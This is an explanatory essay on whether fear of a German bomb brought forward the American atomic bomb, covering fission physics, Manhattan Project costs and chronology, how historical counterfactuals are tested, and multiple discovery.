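# Would the atomic bomb have come later without a race? Technology timing and forecasting when rivals fear each other

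## What is the question, and how was the atomic bomb built?

An atomic bomb gets its explosive force from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States, working with Britain and Canada, built the first ones during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project. It tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Many of the scientists who first pressed for the weapon feared that Germany would build it before anyone else. They had some reason to, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered the reaction behind it in December 1938.

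Germany turned out to be nowhere near building a bomb. ALSOS, a US Army unit ordered to find evidence of German nuclear work, arrested scientists and collected some 400 secret reports, but found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that nobody ever started a German bomb programme, although people often assume that one existed and failed. Germany did have a uranium project, and historians still argue about how hard its physicists tried, but both sides accept that the German state never attempted industrial-scale production.

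So for at least some of the people who worked on it, the American bomb came out of a perceived race, meaning that they believed a rival was pursuing the same technology, whether or not one was. Whether the bomb would have come later, or not at all, without that race depends a good deal on what exactly we imagine removing.

### Three different "what ifs"

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a stated condition had been different. People discussing the bomb tend to treat three different counterfactuals as one.

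In one, there is no world war, so there are no wartime military budgets, no deadline and no government power to commandeer labour and steel. The physics is still known, because the Berlin discovery came nine months before the war. Many of the refugee scientists are also still in America. Enrico Fermi, for example, who later directed the first reactor, left Italy in 1938 after the Fascist government passed its racial laws. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* suggests that in this scenario commercial nuclear power would have arrived later but spread more widely, though it calls this speculative.

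In another scenario, the war happens but Germany does no nuclear work. This might have changed little on the Allied side. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official short history, reports that the United States had little reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war. Officials in Washington would therefore have had much the same grounds for worry. But the Allies knew by 1941 that Germany had set aside a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research, and in this scenario they would not have had that reason to worry.

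The last possibility is that Germany does exactly what it did, and the Allies know it. This removes the fear but leaves the war, the money and the Japanese enemy. Einstein's well-known regret at having signed the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb belongs to this case. Melber (2023), in *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*, quotes him as telling *Newsweek* after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would not succeed. That is evidence about what Einstein would have done, but it doesn't tell us when the bomb would have been built. The answer also depends on when the Allies find out. Gosling puts the stalling of the German effort at about mid-1942, the same summer in which the American one turned towards production, so there was no German failure to know about in 1939.

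A second ambiguity is the length of the delay. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* raises the argument that without Einstein's letter nuclear weapons would never have existed, "or at least not as early as mid-1945", but these are very different claims. A delay of a few months is easy to imagine and would still have mattered a great deal. In *The Manhattan Project*, an encyclopedia essay, the historian Wellerstein judges that such a delay could easily have meant no bombs before an invasion of Japan or the end of the war by other means. "Later" here means anything from months to a few years. "Much later" means something like a decade or more, with the first bomb built under different political conditions. "Never" is a far stronger claim because it requires that no state ever build one, and evidence that the American project only narrowly succeeded barely supports it. By 1942, according to Wellerstein,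 scientists in six countries had asked their governments to support research into military uses of fission.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of protons, which carry positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these versions are called isotopes. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

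Neutrons have no charge, so they can enter a nucleus without being repelled by its protons. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element with little more than half as many protons. They could hardly believe it. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) describes how their colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that starts vibrating when it captures a neutron. In a nucleus as large as uranium's, the repulsion between protons nearly cancels the surface tension that holds the drop together, so the drop can stretch and break in two. Frisch named the process fission.

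Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts. Burning paper yields a few electron volts per molecule, so the ratio, as Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, works it out, is nearly a hundred million to one. Still, one nucleus is tiny. What makes a bomb conceivable is that each fission of uranium-235 also frees about 2.5 neutrons on average, and these can split further nuclei. Suppose that two of them do so every time. The number of fissions then doubles with each generation:

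1, 2, 4, 8, … 2ⁿ after *n* generations

A kilogram of uranium-235 contains roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms, and a chain reaction that doubles at each step could reach them all in about 80 steps. The reaction holds steady, as in a running reactor, if each fission causes exactly one more on average, and it dies out if each causes fewer than one.

Neutrons also escape through the surface of the material. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass. Early estimates of it varied widely. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. In November 1941, an American committee could only place the figure between 2 and 100 kilograms. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison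 to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the true value for pure uranium-235 as about 46 kilograms.

Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so a reactor contains a moderator, a light material such as graphite that slows them down. In a bomb, a chain reaction using slow neutrons would take too long, and the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons and highly concentrated fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction.

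### Two routes to a bomb

The uranium route starts from the 0.7% of natural uranium that is uranium-235 and tries to separate it from the rest. Chemistry is no help, since the two isotopes are chemically identical. Engineers had to exploit a difference in mass of little more than 1%, and any single step that does so achieves very little. The Americans worked on four methods:

- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
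- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more often.
- Thermal diffusion puts uranium between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot side.
- Centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier isotope moves outward. The Americans dropped this method during the war, though it later became the cheapest of the four.

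According to Gosling, one machine using the electromagnetic equipment of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram of uranium-235. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, eventually worked in sequence. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to about 84%. The weapon itself was fairly simple. A gun barrel fired one piece of uranium into another to make a mass well above critical. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and by Nagamiya's figures less than one kilogram split.

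The plutonium route puts the common isotope to use. In a reactor, some of the neutrons from uranium-235 keep the chain reaction going, while uranium-238 absorbs others, as a participant's memoir, *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), explains. The uranium-238 then decays in two steps into plutonium-239, a new element that fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent fuel, although the fuel is so radioactive that the Americans had to do this by remote control behind thick concrete. Popp and colleagues put the yield at about three-quarters of a gram per day for each megawatt of reactor power. The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at a nominal 250 megawatts each:

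0.75 g × 250 × 3 ≈ 560 g per day

The Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kilograms, or roughly eleven days' output.

Plutonium was hard to detonate properly. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these would start the reaction while the two pieces were still coming together. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, therefore had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The detonators had to fire within about a microsecond of each other.

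### Why fissile material took most of the money

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion spent on the project to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge received 63% of it, Hanford 21%, and Los Alamos, the focus of popular histories, 4%. He estimates that about 80% of the total went on plants for making fissile material, and that nearly three-quarters of all spending went on construction rather than operation.

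Each separation step enriches uranium so little that producing a useful quantity takes thousands of steps, and therefore enormous buildings. The gaseous diffusion plant alone housed 2,892 processing tanks, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge was consuming close to 1% of US electricity. Yet by mid-August 1945 it had produced only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

The Americans also ran a crash programme, which means they accepted much higher costs, including duplicated work, in order to finish sooner. They pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel, and several ways of enriching uranium, because nobody knew which would work. In November 1942 the committee in charge decided to skip pilot plants for the main methods and go straight from research to full-scale production. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the uranium process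 cost about three times as much as the plutonium one and produced fewer bombs.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the spending to August 1945 among the four devices produced, which gives an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. This average is a slightly odd measure because most of the money had bought the capacity to make more bombs. By the end of 1945, Hanford could supply plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days.

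### From December 1938 to August 1945

Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first working bomb. Ord divides them into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. Most of the dates below come from Gosling's chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin; their paper appears on 6 January 1939 |
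| 26 January 1939 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reports the discovery at a conference in Washington |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum on a uranium-235 bomb |
| February–March 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identifies plutonium and shows that it fissions |
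| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee concludes that a bomb is feasible, and its report reaches Washington |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| June–September 1942 | Roosevelt gives plant construction to the Army, which creates the Manhattan Engineer District and puts Leslie Groves in charge |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
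| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves detailed plans for production plants and weapons |
| February–August 1943 | Construction begins on the main Oak Ridge plants and the first Hanford reactor; bomb design starts at Los Alamos |
| July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun and reorganises around implosion |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts up |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
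| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima with uranium and Nagasaki with plutonium |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

In his encyclopedia essay, Wellerstein reserves the name "Manhattan Project" for the production programme that began in late 1942, with good reason. The small efforts that Germany, Britain and the United States began in 1939 and 1940 were meant to find out whether fission had any military use, not to manufacture weapons. American spending rose sharply once production began. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, or about $15 million every six days.

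The usual round figure for the whole project is $2 billion. Ord estimates $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, including the modified bombers and the training of their crews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both put spending in the peak year at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product, but Ord gives that year as 1944 and the Congressional Research Service gives it as 1946. The earlier date looks right, since Ord estimates that 51% of the money was spent in 1944. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people. The project was modest compared with the war as a whole. The B-29 bomber program cost about $3 billion, and the entire bomb project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

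## How can a claim about what would have happened be tested?

To say that fear of Germany caused the American bomb is to say that without the fear the bomb would have come later or not at all. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without a German uranium project to check this, and some historians think speculating about it is a waste of time. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, collects several dismissals of this kind and answers that any claim about a cause already involves such speculation.

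Where experiments are impossible, Fearon sees only two ways to check such a claim. We can compare real cases with and without the supposed cause to see whether the outcome varies with it, or we can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. There was only one Manhattan Project, so we need other cases, real or imagined, to compare it with. The other wartime programmes allow some real comparison, but they differed from the American one in many ways besides fear, so a good part of the argument has to be counterfactual.

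### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The usual starting point is a list of six standards that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A claim should state clearly what changes and what outcome follows. The principles linking the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should rewrite as little known history as possible. The linking principles should also fit established theory and established statistics, and have further implications that someone can check against real events.

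An episode from 1940 shows how the standards apply. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University in New York, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as the moderator in a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish but kept the result secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior physicist there. German scientists later wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

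The first step of this counterfactual is very plausible. Pegram keeps quiet and Fermi publishes, as American physicists normally still did. It is also easy to believe that German physicists would have read the paper and rechecked their own figure. The later steps are less plausible, because a working reactor is a long way from a bomb. For the war to go differently, the German state would also have had to pay for plants on the scale of Hanford, and nothing in Fermi's paper would have made it do so. A long series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Four steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only a 41% chance of all happening.

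Fearon puts most weight on cotenability, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A change is cotenable with the rest of the scenario if the facts we rely on could still have held after the change. For example, someone might imagine Germany without the Nazi government, to eliminate the fear of a German bomb, and assume that the American project goes ahead with the same people. But Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who did most to raise the alarm in America, had left Germany to escape Nazi persecution, and without the Nazis he might have stayed. Fearon expects small changes, such as a single policy decision, to pass this test more often than large ones, such as the absence of nationalism. By that measure, "the Allies learn in 1942 that the German project has stalled" is a much better counterfactual than "there is no Second World War", although people may care more about the second.

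The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to supporting this with the claim that the internal combustion engine would have come earlier without railroads. A theory of invention strong enough to imply early cars would presumably imply railroads too. The same problem arises when someone assumes the United States didn't build the bomb and then claims that another state would certainly have built one soon afterwards. That claim needs reasons that don't also make the American bomb certain.

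Fearon doesn't accept Elster's further conclusion that we may only vary things that could really have been otherwise. An inevitable event can still be a cause. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with a bacteria culture that doubles every hour. If it had held 8,000 cells instead of 4,000, it would have held 16,000 an hour later, even though the growth rate ruled out 8,000 at that moment. He therefore treats minimal rewriting as a useful rule but not a universal one. Far-fetched changes are hard to judge because we have little to compare them with, and they cannot show that history nearly went another way, but they can still show which events depended on which others.

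He also doubts that the linking principles can be tested through their predictions. A prediction always rests on extra assumptions, so when it fails we don't know whether the principle or one of the assumptions was wrong. That is a fair objection, but some tests are still better than none. If fear of Germany set the pace of the American project, work should have slowed when that fear eased, unless something else had taken its place. Records of spending and working hours are direct evidence of whether it slowed.

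Working out which of two causes mattered more is harder still. According to Fearon, it requires imagining at least two cases, each with one cause present and the other absent. For the bomb, these would be a world war without fear of a German bomb, and peacetime with that fear. Most popular arguments about the race consider only one of the two.

### Can such arguments be more than storytelling?

Wellerstein (2020), in *What if the Trinity test had failed?*, accepts that we can't know what would have happened, and adds that it is hard enough to know what did happen. He still defends counterfactuals, because calling an event important implies that things would have gone differently without it. He also thinks they correct the habit of assuming that history had to happen as it did. The Trinity test, held in New Mexico in July 1945, could easily have failed. Even after it succeeded, Robert Oppenheimer,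 the director of Los Alamos, gave the first plutonium bomb meant for combat about a 12% chance of performing below its best, not counting component failures.

Wellerstein's own example is a good model because he becomes less confident the further he gets from the change. If the device had produced no nuclear explosion, he thinks Los Alamos would have needed another full test, delaying a plutonium bomb by at least a month or so. He is less sure whether the Americans would have dropped the uranium bomb on schedule, since that depends on what they thought had gone wrong. On whether Japan would have held out longer, he leans towards the war ending at about the same time, but he warns that if it had not, people's existing views about why Japan surrendered would decide the answer.

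That last problem is, to my mind, more serious than plain ignorance.

Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about near misses, where history almost went differently. They tended to reject a near miss when it undermined their preferred account of the past, especially if they liked closure and simplicity. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that politicians do something similar when they defend a policy by claiming that disaster would have followed without it.

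The best protection is to spell out the scenario so that an opponent can attack a particular step. In an example Fearon gives, Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if European leaders had not believed so strongly in attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies, which might have led to other wars. They did not settle the matter, but Sagan could identify exactly which step of the scenario he thought was wrong.

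### What multiple discovery shows

Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time, looks almost like a rerun of history. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases in a paper on whether inventions are inevitable. Potter (2025) reports in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961. Potter's own examples include the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s.

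If Whittle had never lived, we would still have had von Ohain's jet engine. Kelly (2010) states the strongest reading of such cases, that a replay of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Merton went nearly as far in 1961, when he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Some of his evidence is strong. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

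But Merton attached conditions that people often drop. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he says that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He admits that we usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed. He also warns that if fewer people try, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

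A simple model shows how much the number matters. Suppose each group working on a problem has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the hazard rate being the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. If *n* groups work independently, the average wait for the first success is:

1 ÷ (0.5 × *n*) years

Removing one of ten groups lengthens the average wait by only eight days, from 73 to 81, but removing one of two doubles it, from one year to two.

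The lists of multiples don't show how common either situation is, because nobody drew them from a full survey of ideas. They leave out inventions that everybody missed and projects that everybody abandoned. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show multiple discovery is possible, not that it is usual. Potter gives Clancy's tentative estimates as 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and 8% for the chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade. But Clancy finds independent discovery relatively common among ideas that people know will be big, and fission was one of those.

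Critics also dispute what counts as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, observes that two people may reach similar ideas by different routes and describe them in different words. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, which avoids having to judge their content. They found that breakthroughs tend to be multiples. This supports Merton's main claim, though the pattern has a longer tail than his statistical model predicts. Their definition of "the same" is rather loose, however, since two papers can displace an older one without containing the same idea.

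Physicists ran into this problem in 1939. A group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium some seconds after fission. A group in Paris then detected the neutrons that fission itself releases, the ones that can sustain a chain reaction. An American news service reported the French result as a confirmation of the Washington one, which Weart calls an error. The report helped persuade the French that Szilard's request to keep such work secret had come too late.

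Another difficulty is that seemingly independent events can share a cause. On 22 April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. George Thomson in Britain decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Soviet physicists may have reacted to the same news. These men didn't copy one another, but their warnings aren't separate evidence that the time was ripe, because the same French paper prompted them.

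### From the chain reaction to the bomb

The 1939 work is still good evidence that the idea was inevitable. By mid-March, about ten weeks after Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared, physicists in both Paris and New York had detected the neutrons. According to Weart, Columbia was the only place besides Paris running such an experiment, though the French believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the question. Two places is a small number, but news of fission had reached laboratories around the world, and others would probably have taken up the problem before long.

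Weart's partial list of the discoveries behind the bomb looks different further down:

| Discovery | Date | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons, two or three each time | March 1939 | Two teams at Columbia and one in Paris |
| A reactor can sustain a chain reaction, given a suitable moderator | June 1939 – February 1940 | Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union |
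| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi, United States |
| Reactors can produce plutonium | Spring 1940 | Louis Turner, United States |
| It is possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls, Britain |

The last three steps have one entry each, so the multiple discovery of the chain reaction doesn't show that every later step also had several discoverers. Other people may still have thought of those three steps, since the list is partial and secrecy was spreading.

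An engineered system raises a different problem. An idea has to occur to only one person, who can then pass it on for the price of a journal. A bomb needs someone to pay for the factories, and knowing that it is possible doesn't pay for them. Its date is therefore a sum:

date of the idea + wait for a major commitment + time to build

Ord's periods for the American bomb fit this well: about three and a half years of waiting and three of building. Multiple discovery is evidence mainly about the first term. A perceived race could shorten the wait by persuading a government to commit sooner, or shorten the building by persuading it to pay for a crash programme.

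This is why the chain reaction could have been nearly inevitable in 1939 without the bomb of 1945 being nearly inevitable too. Physicists in at least four countries understood that a reactor might work, but only the United States built a bomb during the war. Even the uranium bomb that Frisch and Peierls had worked out in Birmingham used uranium enriched at Oak Ridge.

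## Did belief in a German bomb cause the American one?

Fear of a German bomb can't alone explain why the American government committed itself to building one when it did. Nearly everyone who pressed for an atomic bomb between 1939 and 1941 gave Germany as a reason, but they had been afraid for about two years before the United States did very much. To find out what their fear contributed, we can ask whether each event that led to the commitment would have happened without the fear.

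### Einstein's letter

Fear of a German bomb plainly caused the 1939 warning to Roosevelt. Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because he saw its military uses. In the summer of 1939 he and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, decided to warn the president, and Einstein agreed to sign the letter. In the passage reproduced in World War Two Daily's *October 9, 1941* (2019), Einstein called it "conceivable — though much less certain" that extremely powerful bombs would follow. The dossier sent with the letter was more alarming. According to the National Academies, it contained an argument, based on information from Berlin, that German scientists would very likely organise a massive effort to build a weapon. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the papers in October, and Roosevelt understood that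 Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up".

It was a small step, though. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the project, the committee mentioned a bomb as a possibility in its first report and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The committee's Army member doubted that a bomb would work but agreed to spend $6,000.

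In an essay on whether the bomb needed Einstein, Wellerstein argues that history would have changed very little without the letter. Others had already told Roosevelt about fission, and he might have set up something like the committee anyway. The committee may not have been necessary either, since by early 1941 it had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. Ord considers Szilard the most important person in getting the government involved at all, but he too describes the result as a quite limited commitment.

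Wellerstein's case about the letter is persuasive, but the fear behind it would have existed without it. If Einstein had refused to sign, Szilard would have been just as frightened and would presumably have tried another way to reach the government. The letter is famous partly because officials publicized it after Hiroshima, when, according to Wellerstein, they slipped it into many early copies of the Smyth Report. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so if he had thought the bomb necessary, it was hard for anyone else to object.

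### The push from Britain

Fear had much larger effects in Britain. Frisch and Peierls had time to think about uranium because, as enemy aliens, they could not do secret war work. In May 1939, the physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of the critical mass: 44 tons, or 13 if the uranium was surrounded by a material that reflected neutrons back. Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 instead, and calculated a critical mass small enough for an aircraft to carry.

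Frisch and Peierls were explicit about Germany in their memorandum of March 1940. They warned that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and wrote that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted Britain to start production quickly even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. When people later asked Frisch why he hadn't dropped the matter and told nobody, he answered, in a passage Ord quotes, that Britain was at war and that "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". This is unusually direct evidence, since Frisch was explaining why he had rejected the alternative we want to imagine. But it is a recollection, and he gave the war itself as one of his two reasons.

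Someone else could have come up with the idea of a fast-neutron uranium bomb, but perhaps not soon. According to Ord, the Americans did not consider one for two years, until the British told them about it. Soviet physicists worked it out for themselves. If Frisch and Peierls had kept quiet, Britain would have had much less reason to set up a bomb committee in the spring of 1940.

That committee, codenamed MAUD, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The US Department of Energy attributes the report's influence to its concrete production plans, which came from scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected. (Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran American war research, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was his deputy.)

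The cost estimates were also far too low. The committee put the cost of a uranium-235 plant at $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Gosling reports that an American review that autumn raised the estimate to between $50 million and $100 million, but the true cost was at least $870 million. It's quite possible that an accurate estimate would have persuaded nobody. If so, underestimating the cost, as well as misjudging Germany, helped produce a bomb by 1945.

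### How Bush came round

Bush was an obstacle until the summer of 1941, and Ord lists him with Briggs among the people who held the American programme back. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist at Princeton, passed on a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg and that the Americans ought to hurry. Bush responded only by asking the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its first report disappointed him by focusing on nuclear power instead of weapons, and the second, on 11 July, disappointed him too.

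A few days after that second report, Gosling writes, Bush and Conant received a draft of the MAUD report from their liaison office in London. Briggs also had a copy, but he filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, the leading experimental physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and the two argued for action in Washington. Szilard said after the war that Oliphant should be the first to receive a medal for "meddling foreigners" if Congress ever created one.

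According to Gosling's dates, Bush had the draft before Oliphant arrived, which complicates the usual story that Oliphant rescued a lost report. Oliphant's visit probably mattered more for winning over Lawrence and other American physicists, whose support Bush needed.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant said on hearing the plans in September 1941, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." His argument applied only if someone was going to make a bomb. Szilard had argued for racing Germany in 1939, but this had little effect while senior officials thought a bomb was decades away or impossible. Fear made the bomb worth almost any expense, and the MAUD report convinced officials that they could have one during the war. They needed both beliefs before they would act.

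Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. He did not wait for Arthur Compton, the Chicago physicist in charge of the Academy's reviews, to finish checking the British conclusions, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt limited discussion of policy to a handful of people and said he could find the money. Bush (1942) reported that he had followed the president's instructions by expediting the work "in every way possible".

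Historians disagree about whether this was the decision to build the bomb. Reed notes that the official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, thought so, while the Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush* treats a short note of approval from Roosevelt the following January as the decision. Wellerstein (2016), in *FDR and the bomb*, distinguishes three approvals: exploratory research in 1939, a larger pilot programme in late 1941 and full production in mid-1942. His account fits the funding best, because the $400,000 Lawrence received in December 1941 to continue his work on electromagnetic separation did not commit anyone to building Oak Ridge.

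*Inventing a Climate of Opinion*, the historian Stanley Goldberg's 1992 *Isis* article on how Bush built support, has a title that fits the order of events. Bush sought approval before his reviewers had finished. He forwarded their final report in late November, and Roosevelt took until 19 January to answer. By then, the Nuclear Museum notes, Bush had already started the work.

The October meeting took place two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war can't have caused it, but it may well have caused what came next. Once the country was fighting, a decisive weapon was attractive whatever Germany was doing. In March 1942 Bush gave Roosevelt both reasons. According to Arjun Makhijani's 1995 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the choice of target, Bush wrote that the bomb "might be determining in the war effort" and that it would be an exceedingly serious matter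 if the enemy got there first.

American fear of a German bomb peaked a few months later. In June 1942 Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence to support this. He had assumed that German physicists were as clever as American ones and had started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him argue for the faster programme he wanted.

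Roosevelt approved full production that same summer, when fear of a German bomb was at its peak. Wellerstein suggests that the Americans grew more worried that the Germans were already building a bomb partly because they had become convinced that they could soon build one themselves. Growing technical confidence could therefore have produced both the fear and the decision to build.

Wellerstein thinks that if the British had not pushed the Americans and matters had stayed as they were in early 1941, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by July or August 1945. Ord believes that individuals such as Oliphant may have shifted the date by a year or more. But the Americans would almost certainly have made some progress without the British, since Seaborg's group had already shown that plutonium fissions, and several physicists were complaining about how slowly Briggs worked.

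Without the British push, a bomb would probably still have been built, but not by 1945. That push began with a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, and Frisch said he wrote it out of fear of Germany. So that fear probably did bring the bomb forward, more through their memorandum than through Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

### What the Allies knew, and when

To judge whether the work slowed as the fear eased, we need to know when the Allies learned the truth about the German program. Wellerstein writes that their confidence grew gradually, and most of the dates below are his. The summer 1943 date comes from FAS (1994), a Federation of American Scientists publication, which adds that the British made no intense effort to alert the Americans.

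| Date | What Allied scientists and officials believed |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton warns that German bombs could fall in 1943 |
| Summer 1943 | British atomic scientists learn that Germany is not going to get a bomb |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere, and tells the Americans |
| January 1944 | Groves replies that he can't accept this as final |
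| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of the same congressmen that there *had been* a serious race in the early part of the effort |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of ALSOS, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one in a reasonable time |
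| Spring 1945 | Allied troops seize the remaining German laboratories, materials and scientists |

The British had good sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany and spied for them. They saw no sign of factories, and they could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons programme. Groves objected that this was negative evidence. Germany reportedly had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest, so he wanted someone to explain those facts away before he relaxed. He was right that failing to see a project doesn't prove that none exists, but almost no intelligence report could have met his standard. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb, however remote, could justify nearly anything.

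Preston (2017) argues that this combination of uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies until shortly before Germany's surrender. That fits Groves's stated position well but is harder to reconcile with how little the Allies did to reduce the uncertainty. Ord is surprised that they apparently did so little spying on the German programme, a main reason for their own, until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. Officials who would have stopped if Germany had stopped should have been desperate to find out whether it had, so the limited spying fits better with an intention to build the bomb anyway.

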